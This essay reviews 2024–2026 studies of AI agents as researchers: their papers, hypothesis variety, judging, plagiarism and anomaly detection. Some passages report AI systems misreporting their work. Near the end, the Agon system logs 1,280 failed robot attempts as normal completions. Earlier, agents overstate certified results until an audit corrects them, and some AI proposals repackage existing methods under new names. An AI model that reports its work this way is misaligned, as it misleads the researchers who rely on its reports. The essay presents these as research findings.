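Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote its ideas without running any experiments, whereas people usually try something, see it fail and change the idea. Agents can now do this too, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well. It used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the answers could not have been in any model's training text or online. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model can handle.

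An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each question, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and time on graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if they were reviewing for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave its persona paper a 2 ("Reject") and its other paper a 1 ("Strong Reject").

Both reviewers found the opening hypotheses reasonable and interesting, and noticed that they resembled their own early approaches. The problems began when the agents got bad results. They tended to test their most ambitious idea first, on a small or artificial dataset, then drop it as soon as the test failed and move on to something safer. One reviewer observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after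 five. On the other question, it rejected six approaches in fourteen hours. With 110 hours left, it stuck with those rejections and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work.

AI reviewing tools raised many of the objections that human reviewers raised later, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they left more than half of each budget for model use unspent. They rarely went back to the raw data, as Le Verrier did with the observations of Uranus before he ruled anything out.

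There are good reasons to be cautious about this result, which rests on two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing about what doesn't work. Kirgis and colleagues reran the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same failures, although that agent did find realistic data to test on. Some of them attribute the failures to a lack of creativity, others to poor reasoning or a habit of fixing on an early belief. Several of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they say this could have biased the study.

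### A society of agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues (November 2026), is a much larger test, which Maier (2026) summarises in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 human laboratories shared a chat system and a preprint server (a site for papers that haven't been through a journal). They wrote 936 studies, with code and data, and reviewed one another's work. People chose the topics, hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

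In one comparison, two of Google's Gemini models rated 202 papers by AI agents and 202 matched human preprints from the same months, with the authors' names removed. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for claiming no more than the evidence supported. Human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 points higher for significance. According to Maier, the agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured routine for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

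The novelty gap of 0.39 points is small, and it is harder to trust because both raters were language models that read the text without running the code. Elsewhere in the same project, Ahmad's team tested 21 text-only judges, and all of them failed a basic check against text with its words scrambled.

A second comparison gave a much bigger gap. Continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones, was the agents' most popular subject. Ahmad's team set the agents' 125 main studies on it against 166 papers that major conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026:

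- 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or type of problem, and 20% of the agent studies did.
- 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, and 11% of the agent studies did.

In most of their studies, the agents only diagnosed a fault in a test set-up they had built themselves. When agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into something other researchers could use.

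This is probably the most striking number against AI ideas from 2026, but it overstates the difference. Conferences, which favour new methods that beat old ones, had selected the human papers, while the agent studies had passed no such filter. The agents' community also gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, so agents had less reason to invent something. Only 22.6% of all its studies reported that the main hypothesis was supported. A matched set of ordinary human preprints on continual learning would be a fairer comparison. The 90% would very likely fall, but it is hard to believe that it would fall to 20%.

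### The case for the agents

Two papers from September 2026 point the other way. The first, *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), describes a Google system that tries to improve on published work. It lists the weaknesses of an existing method, writes ideas for fixing them and ranks the ideas by novelty. It then tries the best ones on part of the benchmark before running a full test. It feeds failed ideas into the next round, something the agents on the NeurIPS questions did badly. The system beat the published method in 86 of 107 papers from leading AI conferences, by 25% on average.

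Most of the reviewers of the resulting papers were AI systems, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that nine human reviewers read 33 of the papers and judged them on a par with accepted human papers. It also notes that ScientistTwo used Claude Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments, the same model that the NeurIPS authors had rejected. The software around a model, or the kind of task, evidently matters a great deal.

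The task may matter more, because human authors had already identified each problem as worth solving, built or chosen the benchmark, and published a first solution. ScientistTwo then had a score to raise. Competing researchers improve on most successful papers within a year or two, and that doesn't always make them more original than the first team. The original authors also had no chance to respond with an improvement of their own.

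Gusev and Bernal Neira removed most of that help. They gave groups of agents the scope of a field, a collection of papers, some software and an instruction to make real progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. The agents ran mainly on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which were among the strongest public models at the time, and some of the earliest work used GPT-5.6 Sol. Within a few weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers in five areas of optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. The subscriptions cost $800 a month.

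Three examples give an idea of the size of the contributions. In one draft, the agents studied how large a heat reservoir must be for the usual textbook formulas to describe a system on the verge of changing phase. Earlier work had shown that a reservoir of order N² is enough for a system of size N. The agents showed that, for the systems they studied, the true scale is N^1.5. If N is 10,000, that cuts the order of magnitude from 100 million to one million. In another draft, they disproved a published conjecture about approximations used in optimisation, with a computer-checked proof. They also found two errors in someone else's analysis of a quantum algorithm.

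Gusev and Bernal Neira call most of the work solid research of ordinary importance. They argue that this is the right standard because most science is what Kuhn called normal science. They think agents have already passed many working researchers, including the two of them. A typical researcher in these fields publishes a few papers a year.

The work has no human comparison group. The researchers chose areas near their own expertise and found no major error in the part they had checked. They estimate that a full review, at three working days per item, would take one person more than seven months. One episode shows why the review matters. The agents first reported certified results for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps, and the final draft has 203. The agents caught the mistake without human help, which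 counts in their favour, but a reader of the first version would have believed the larger number.

This does not necessarily conflict with the failures on the NeurIPS questions. An agent can tell whether it has proved a sharper bound, but it would have much more trouble telling whether it has picked the right evidence to settle a vague question about personas.

### Which human ideas, and which AI?

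These comparisons rarely tested AI against people's best ideas. In the 2024 study, 37 of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and the other 12 already had one. On average, the writers ranked their idea in the top 43% of those they had worked on. The AI entries were the ideas the agent ranked highest, about 3.5% of the roughly 1,400 distinct ideas it had produced across the seven topics. This selection is defensible because AI can easily produce many ideas and discard most of them. But scientists also discard ideas, over months or years, and a ten-day assignment leaves out most of that process.

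Later studies lean toward humans instead. The researchers who graded Claude Opus 4.8 had spent months on their questions, while the agent had six days, and conferences had accepted the continual-learning papers. The strength of the human work may explain the difference, since AI looked best against people's middling ideas and worst against their finished, selected work.

A cleaner design gives both sides the same question and the same information. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) did this with questions about racial and gender inequality. Human and AI contributors proposed theories and made predictions before they saw the evidence, then kept or revised their theories afterwards. The study concluded that the two have complementary strengths, and it calls for trials that randomly assign each stage of research to people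 or to AI. It is one of the few comparisons outside computing. Another is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI ideas derived from their own papers.

This evidence dates quickly, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results from 2024 are not a reliable guide to what current models can or can't do. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a failure is evidence about one model on one date, while a success still counts later because newer models add to it. They cite a benchmark of 70 tasks from real scientific workflows, such as running simulations and fitting models. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%.

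Those tasks measure whether an agent can do the work. The NeurIPS reviewers had no complaint about that, but they objected to the choice of experiments and to how little the ideas improved after a setback. More engineering skill might help indirectly, since an agent that can run a proper test quickly is less likely to abandon a good hypothesis after a poor test. It might also just produce more papers of the same kind. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more questions, with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 among the models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 24 days after the date on their paper.

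## How do AI hypotheses differ from those scientists write?

Two sets of ideas can earn the same average score even if one contains twenty unrelated proposals and the other contains twenty versions of a single good one. A reviewer who reads them one at a time would hardly notice the difference, so researchers give people and models the same starting point and compare their hypotheses as groups.

### Puzzles from 121,640 preprints

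The largest comparison is a survey of 6,749 scientists, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version claimed in its title that AI lacks the imagination "to diverge or negate". The current version, from December 2026, still applies the claim about negation to every model, but limits the claim about divergence to models that don't reason step by step.

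The team collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, mostly in biology and medicine, with some chemistry and social science. They turned each one into a test:

1. OpenAI's o3-mini read the whole paper and listed the hypotheses the authors had stated.
2. The same model read only the introduction and the review of earlier work, then wrote out the puzzle behind the paper and the facts needed to understand it.
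3. Software discarded any puzzle or background containing a sentence too close in meaning to one of the authors' hypotheses.
4. Each of 26 language models received what was left and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

The third step matters because a puzzle can reveal its answer. The team set the cutoff using 20,000 paraphrases of real hypotheses, and it caught 95% of them. Two people then read 300 of the surviving puzzles. One judged that 92% gave no hint of the direction of the authors' hypotheses, and the other said 82%. To limit contamination, the team also excluded the preprint site arXiv, because developers commonly train language models on its papers.

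The team invited 112,101 authors to rate AI hypotheses about their own puzzles. About 6% took part, and 5,259 gave usable ratings. Each scored five hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue them. The team chose the five that differed most from one another, so the authors saw a more varied set than any one model would normally produce.

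The survey included no ratings of human hypotheses, so it can't show whether they are better or worse than the AI ones. The models are also old by now, and the newest date from around the middle of 2025. Seven were reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek R1, and 19 were not. All of them received a puzzle that a scientist had already found.

### Expecting no effect

Bao and colleagues use "null hypothesis" to mean a claim that an effect people expect is absent, for example, that a popular supplement makes no difference to sleep. (In statistics the term usually means the default assumption of no effect, which researchers try to reject with a test.) Such a claim can be meaningful, since a field that accepts it will stop relying on the effect and look elsewhere.

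Of the human-written papers, 0.8% included at least one null hypothesis. Every model, including one that could search the web, proposed null hypotheses far less often. The models still proposed them less often than humans when given richer background material.

The difference is statistically solid, but people propose a null hypothesis in only about eight of every thousand papers, so it can't account for much of the difference between an ordinary AI hypothesis and an ordinary human one. Hindsight may also play a part, because people write papers after they have seen the results. A team that looked for an effect and found nothing can present the absence as its hypothesis, while the models had no results to draw on. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that authors drew on experience and preliminary findings that no prompt could supply.

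Their explanation for the gap is that journals rarely publish null results, so models rarely read them. Much of what scientists know about failure stays in notebooks and conversations. Also, a claim like "A has nothing to do with B" is interesting only if people expected a connection, so a model has to know what a field expects before it can propose the opposite. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, for instance by training a model on more null results.

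Some of the most important null results in science were ones nobody had predicted. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that some astronomers had blamed for Uranus drifting from its predicted orbit. They expected to detect this motion but did not.

### Do the models all give the same answer?

Variety can be high at one level and low at another, whether among one model's answers to repeated requests, between different models, or across the topics a whole field studies. For example, if a thousand laboratories each asked a model about the same puzzle and all received the same five very different hypotheses, each laboratory would see plenty of variety, but the field would have only five ideas.

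Researchers usually measure variety with embeddings. Software converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity between two lists is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

On this measure, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found little variety in models' answers to everyday requests, such as a motto for a social media page. The team collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When the team asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

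Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11. But answers to the same request share a topic, a format and many words even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer's team went back to the original answers and compared pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, at least 61% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, so the models do repeat themselves, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

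People might also give the same answers as one another. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and nobody knows how many people would choose it if asked. Schaeffer's team ran a small pilot with paid participants but dropped the results because they suspected most of the answers came from AI.

Rewording the request can make the answers somewhat less repetitive. Telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

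Unlike the hivemind work, Bao's study concerns science and compares models with humans. Given the same puzzle, the non-reasoning models proposed hypotheses that were much more alike than the other groups' were. The reasoning models' hypotheses varied more, with a spread of 0.15 against 0.09 on one measure, and did not differ significantly from those of human authors.

This probably settles the matter for the models and measure that Bao and colleagues used, but the measure is crude. As they point out, embeddings don't separate the things a hypothesis is about from the relation or mechanism it proposes. "This protein speeds up the disease" and "this protein slows the disease" could have almost identical embeddings, although they are rival hypotheses. Two sets of hypotheses could therefore have the same spread but contain very different kinds of ideas.

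### Mostly bridges

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the kinds of research ideas that humans and language models produce, using 11,683 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those studies and proposed a new idea, with a motivation (why the work is needed) and a method.

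Another language model then classified every human and AI idea by motivation and method, using seven categories for each. Its labels closely matched those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers. For two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the team also reduced each idea to one sentence and recorded its main verb.

| What the idea does | Human papers | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
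| Motivation: connect separate literatures, methods or evidence | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Main verb "integrate" (two models) | 2.4% | 34.2% |
| Main verb "replace" (two models) | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| Main verb "decouple" (two models) | 2.3% | 0.2% |

The models rely heavily on combining existing ideas. They neglect ideas that replace a faulty component, separate two things that earlier work had mixed together, or express a loose idea in precise mathematical terms. Human papers also more often aim to explain or measure something.

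Chen and colleagues measured the overall gap as the share of ideas that would have to change category for the human and AI percentages to match across the seven kinds of motivation. They calculated it by adding up the differences between the percentages and halving the total. The gap was 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model closest to humans.

Individually, the AI ideas were not necessarily worse. The model that sorted the ideas also scored how precisely each one identified the problem, from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60, and the human papers scored 2.56. Bridging can also be valuable, as Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was. The trouble is that about half the AI ideas follow this one pattern, compared with about one in eight human ideas.

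The set-up may have encouraged this preference, since anyone asked to find gaps across half a dozen abstracts will be tempted to propose a bridge between them. The preference remained when Chen and colleagues tried different prompts. Giving two of the models summaries of the full papers made their ideas slightly less like the human ones. But the human researchers drew on failed experiments, colleagues and years of reading rather than that set of abstracts, and reviewers had already rejected many of the weaker human ideas. A fairer test would give the models more than other people's abstracts to work from.

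Reasoning reduced variety in Chen and colleagues' study, whereas in Bao's study the reasoning models were the more varied ones. When Chen and colleagues switched on thinking mode, the share of bridging motivations rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The two results are compatible if reasoning changes the subject matter of a model's hypotheses but not the kind of contribution they propose. "Integrate imaging with genetics" and "integrate diet with sleep data" are far apart in an embedding but count as the same kind of contribution. The studies also differ in design. Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off within the same model, but they tested only two models this way, one of them small. Bao and colleagues compared seven reasoning models with 19 others that differ in many ways besides reasoning, so something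 else may have produced the extra variety.

### Borrowed ideas

An idea can also look new only because nobody recognises the source. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research was plagiarised and to look for the originals. The 50 documents included:

- 36 new proposals, which they generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the code from Si and colleagues' 2024 study
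- four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples
- ten papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system from 2024

The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method matches one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that a large part came from two or three earlier papers without credit. For documents that scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the researchers who wrote the supposed sources. Those researchers confirmed the borrowing in 24% of the documents. Including unconfirmed cases, the figure was 36%. The experts rated only two of the 50 documents completely original.

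One of the published examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to estimate how unsure a language model is of its answer. The method matched a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues step by step, under new names. For example, it used the name "resonance graph" for the earlier paper's weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected). Lin and colleagues agreed that the methods were the same. The expert reviewers in Si's study had missed the match, so some of the AI ideas' lead in novelty there may have come from new names for existing methods.

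Software did little better. The system that wrote the proposals checked them against published papers and discarded only about 1%. To test such checks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 real papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the match 89% of the time when it saw the disguised version next to the original, but only 51% of the time when it had to find the original through a literature search, so the hard part is finding the right paper to compare. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 it checked.

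The 24% figure may be too high, because the experts were looking for copying. In four cases the source's author lowered the score by two points or more. Authors may also be quick to recognise their own work in somebody else's. More importantly, nobody searched for the sources of human proposals in the same way. Scientists also repeat earlier work without knowing it, so the human rate would not be zero. The study tested AI systems from 2024, and newer ones search the literature more thoroughly. Even so, the study shows that a reviewer's impression of novelty is weak evidence that an idea is new to the field.

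### Which ideas scientists would take up

In Bao's survey, the strongest single predictor of scientists' willingness to pursue an AI hypothesis was its similarity to hypotheses they had published, followed by how likely they thought it was to be true. An extra point for probability was associated with about two and a half times as large an increase in willingness as an extra point for novelty or feasibility. The analysis compared each scientist's ratings with that scientist's own average, so differences in how harshly scientists rated did not distort the results.

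The authors also rated hypotheses close to their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. This may reflect conservatism, but it may also reflect knowledge, because they had already studied the question and knew which answers had held up.

Senior scientists were less willing than junior scientists to pursue AI hypotheses, although both groups rated the quality of the hypotheses about the same. This difference was by far the largest in the social sciences, where AI hypotheses also received the lowest ratings. Whether a scientist had used AI in earlier research made no significant difference.

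Everyone in the survey knew that the hypotheses came from AI. Senior scientists may distrust AI, or they may be too busy with their own work to take up anyone else's ideas, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. A blind test that included human hypotheses could. Respondents also didn't have to commit money or staff to an idea, so their stated willingness to pursue one is weak evidence that they would.

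### Language models as judges

Bao and colleagues used the scientists' ratings to check whether a language model could replace them as raters. The correlation between an LLM judge's scores and the scientists' scores never rose above 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The LLM judges gave nearly everything a moderately good score, and encouraging them to use the extremes of the scale barely changed this.

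A research agent running on o4-mini agreed with scientists about novelty much more often when it compared two hypotheses directly than when it scored them separately. The researchers tested it on 5,000 set-aside pairs of hypotheses that scientists had ranked. In direct comparisons, it agreed with the scientist 61% of the time. Its separate scores put the hypotheses in the right order only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. Ties probably explain part of this, because scores that bunch together often fail to rank a pair at all. In direct comparisons, however, the AI judges sometimes changed their answer when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

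The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Bao and colleagues warn that this may be because a judge favours text from systems trained on similar data. They may be right, but the human reviewers in Si's study also rated AI ideas as more novel. Nobody else scored the human hypotheses in Bao's survey, so the judges' novelty ratings can't be checked against other scores.

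A model that the team trained on the scientists' ratings did better. Its biology version, built on Qwen3-14B, agreed with the experts' novelty ranking 69% of the time. Two reviewers of the same conference papers agree about 61% of the time on which of two papers is better, but this is only a rough comparison because judging a finished paper differs from judging a one-sentence hypothesis.

This affects how much weight to give LiveIdeaBench, a test of scientific idea generation. In *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (2024, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026), Ruan, Wang and colleagues gave 41 models one keyword at a time, such as "ecotoxicology", and asked for ideas of up to 100 words. The 1,180 keywords came from 22 fields. A panel of language models scored the ideas for originality, feasibility and clarity. It also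 graded how much the ideas for each keyword differed, from D for the same idea twice to A for different ideas about different problems.

A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its idea score. The correlation was 0.36, so general ability accounts for about 13% of the variation in idea scores. QwQ-32B-preview had about the same idea score as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it ranked fourth from last on general ability and Claude ranked first. If this holds for newer models, those that are better at solving problems will not necessarily have better ideas.

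No humans took the test, and its judges are of a kind that agreed weakly with experts in Bao's survey. Ruan and colleagues did compare their judges with human experts on one subject, partial differential equations, and found encouraging agreement, especially on originality. A single keyword contains no puzzle to explain, so the test measures how freely a model produces ideas on a subject, but gives little information about whether any of them would be meaningful.

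### Is science covering fewer topics?

Bao and colleagues looked for signs of change across whole fields in about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They represented each paper as an embedding and each field as a circle. The circle's centre is the average of the field's embeddings, and its radius is their average distance from the centre.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the centres of both fields moved away from their 2010 positions faster than before. In medicine the radius briefly grew and then shrank. The share of abstracts that didn't report any absent effect or relationship had been falling, but it rose sharply in both fields, more so in medicine, where more of the research involves AI. To check whether AI editing might be deleting reports of absent effects, the team had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019. The share stayed the same,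 so editing alone doesn't explain the rise.

These trends are consistent with AI narrowing science, but they don't establish it. The analysis did not identify which authors had used AI, and the average distance from a centre is a crude measure of how many topics a field covers. In medicine, Covid research also drew in scientists from many fields after 2020 and then faded, which could have moved the centre and changed the radius even without AI.

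Bao and colleagues cite other evidence, including a 2026 *Nature* paper by Hao and colleagues that links AI tools to a narrower focus in science. James Evans is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.

More papers do not necessarily cover more topics. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted 33.5% more mathematics preprints in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The number rose in 29 of 30 subfields, so it is unlikely that AI is simply drawing mathematicians into a few areas. But the count doesn't measure whether the papers within each subfield are becoming more alike.

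If AI is narrowing science, the main cause may be how scientists use the models rather than a lack of variety in what the models suggest. In Bao's survey, reasoning models offered as wide a spread of hypotheses as human authors did, but the scientists preferred the probable and familiar ones. Bao and colleagues suggest that this preference, together with AI's usefulness for topics that already have plenty of data, could shrink a field even when the suggestions are varied. A more inventive model would then help less than hoped, because scientists would still pick familiar ideas.

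## Can AI notice an anomaly and explain it?

In most of the comparisons so far, a person had found the puzzle before the AI saw it. Finding a puzzle often starts with noticing an anomaly, which people can easily miss.

### From surprise to explanation

Thomas Kuhn made anomalies central to his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). One of his main cases is Wilhelm Röntgen, who was experimenting in 1895 with an electrical tube wrapped in black paper when a chemically coated screen nearby began to glow. Nothing known to come out of the tube should have reached it. Röntgen investigated for several weeks before he announced the discovery of X-rays. Kuhn notes that at least one other researcher had already seen such a glow without recognizing its importance.

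Kuhn also described an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman gave people brief glimpses of playing cards, including impossible ones such as a black four of hearts. At first, people confidently named these as ordinary cards. Even when they saw the impossible cards for forty times as long as they needed to recognize ordinary ones, they got more than a tenth of them wrong.

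Getting from an anomaly to a new hypothesis takes four skills:

1. **Detecting a deviation.** This requires an expectation exact enough for a result to violate it. Röntgen knew that the screen should have stayed dark.
2. **Suspecting an error.** Most odd results come from a bad sample, a faulty instrument or a slip in the analysis, and checking for these is cheaper than rethinking a theory.
3. **Doubting the theory.** If the result survives the checks, some accepted belief is wrong or incomplete.
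4. **Proposing a cause.** This is the step that Peirce called abduction.

People can notice an anomaly without being able to explain it. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years before general relativity explained it. Kuhn argued that scientists rarely abandon a theory until they have another to replace it.

In the 1990s, Kevin Dunbar sat in on meetings at leading molecular biology laboratories to see how scientists treat surprises. Roughly half of all findings were unexpected. The biologists usually first suspected a problem with their method, such as the wrong temperature or a contaminated sample. They mostly began looking for a new explanation when the result kept coming back or similar surprises turned up in related experiments. Because surprises are so common, ignoring a single odd result is often sensible, and an AI system that treated every one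 as a discovery would do science badly.

### Dunbar's genetics task

Dunbar also based a laboratory task on the work that won Jacques Monod and François Jacob a Nobel Prize in the 1960s, which showed how genes control other genes. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has genes for making an enzyme, β-gal, that breaks down the sugar lactose, but it makes the enzyme only when lactose is present. Participants had to work out how three other genes, P, I and O, control β-gal production. They first learned about a case in which one gene switches another on, so most began by looking for a gene that switches on β-gal production.

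In the simulated cell, I and O hold production back and P does nothing. These experiments lead to the answer:

1. Give a normal cell no lactose. It makes no enzyme.
2. Disable I or O and again give no lactose. The cell makes the enzyme anyway. This is the anomaly, because losing a gene that switches production on should not increase output.
3. Disable P. Nothing changes, so P plays no role.
4. Use a cell with two chromosomes, and disable I on only one. Control returns, because the working I gene sends out a chemical that reaches both chromosomes.
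5. Do the same with O. The chromosome with the broken O keeps producing, because O can only physically block the genes next to it.

Many of Dunbar's participants kept looking for the switch, and some ignored or distorted results that didn't fit. Those who instead set out to explain why a damaged cell made so much enzyme were the most likely to find the answer.

### GPT-4 in the same laboratory

Ding and Li (2025), in *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch*, gave a version of the task to GPT-4 on 12 April 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so it is now several generations old. GPT-4 designed experiments, and one of the researchers ran each one in a simulated laboratory and reported back the result. Ding and Li compared GPT-4 with university participants, using data that Takeshi Okada and Herbert Simon had collected for a 1997 study.

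| | GPT-4 | People, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the final answer, out of 4 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Hypotheses | 5 | 14 |
| Different types of hypothesis | 2 | 7.8 |
| Experiments | 12 | 13.9 |
| Experiments needed for the answer | 4 | 9.7 |
| Minutes taken | 13 | 23 |

GPT-4 proposed all five of its hypotheses at once and then all twelve experiments at once, whereas people tended to run an experiment, look at the result and decide what to do next. GPT-4 never tried the experiments with two chromosomes, so it couldn't find out how I and O work. It was highly confident in its hypotheses and didn't revise any of them, even those the results didn't support. A second run the next day also scored 1.

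GPT-4's biggest mistake was to conclude that P helps to switch production on. That is true of the real bacterium, and GPT-4 recognised the textbook case, but it was false in the simulated laboratory. GPT-4's answer on O was also close to the textbook, which describes O as the place where the chemical from I attaches. GPT-4 was therefore repeating known biology, even where the simulation differed from it.

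Ding and Li conclude that generative AI cannot detect anomalies in experimental results, but two runs of one model can't support such a broad claim. People also scored less than half marks on average, and the gap between their average and GPT-4's score was smaller than the typical spread among people's scores. The most informative result is probably that GPT-4 failed by relying on its prior knowledge over the results it was shown.

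### An expectation to violate

A model can predict very well without having a law that an anomaly could contradict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 10 million simulated records of planets moving under Newton's law. Given a planet's past positions, the transformer predicted the next one almost perfectly.

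The team then tested whether the network had learned anything like gravity. They trained it further on examples of the force on each planet and had it predict other forces. Software then searched for a formula to match the predictions, much as BACON searched for Kepler's law. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and left out distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when the team applied it to a simple model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

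A network like this would probably be poor at recognizing anomalies. Uranus's drift surprised astronomers because one law covered every planet and this planet broke it. A model that uses a different rule for each sample can fit an odd planet with another rule.

But this network was trained only on orbits, whereas language models have also been trained on text about Newton. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a planet's positions with ten values of the force and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor, though the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces.

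### Noticing without a hint

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice strange physical behaviour without being told to expect it. The test, LongChang, puts a model in a simulated room where it can push, throw or hold balls and boxes and build simple instruments, such as a pendulum. The prompt asks the model only to explore freely and report what it learns. Fourteen of the fifteen rooms each break one law of ordinary physics. In one, for example, heavier objects fall more slowly. The remaining room is normal.

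To count as a discovery, a report had to state the altered law fully and support it with experiments. GPT-6 Astra did this in 7 of its 42 runs in the altered rooms (16.7%). The other 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.7, never did. The test did not include Anthropic's strongest models, the Claude Fable series.

In one room, a hidden force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten time units. GPT-6 Astra was holding a blue ball for a planned collision test when the red one started to move by itself. The model postponed the test, measured the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw much the same thing but continued with its plan.

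When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue for each room, its success rate rose only to 28.6%. Most of its failures must therefore have come after it noticed the anomaly. This is less clear for the weaker models, because the team did not give them the hint.

Agents have missed more obvious faults than a drifting ball. *Agon (2026)* describes a research system in which a robot's control program never touched its target in 1,280 attempts, yet the system recorded every attempt as a normal completion. The paper calls this "anomaly blindness". The agent still accepted videos of the robot's gripper closing on empty air as valid evidence. This is an anecdote from one system, but a human watching the videos would have caught the problem at once.

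An anomaly may also be hard to notice because it happens only once. People who watch for rare events become less alert as the events get rarer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) looked for a similar effect in three small open models, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model repeatedly called a software tool that failed at a rate between one call in five and one in 10,000. Mao expected the models' explanations to grow longer as failures became rarer and more surprising, then to shrink once failures were too rare to stand out from noise.

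The design was poorly suited to testing rare failures. If a tool fails once in 10,000 calls, the chance of seeing no failure in 50 calls is 0.9999⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Mao's first round produced no failures at the three lowest rates, which could easily have been mistaken for a sharp drop in the models' attention. He then ran a second round with one guaranteed failure in each test, after a partly artificial history of successes.

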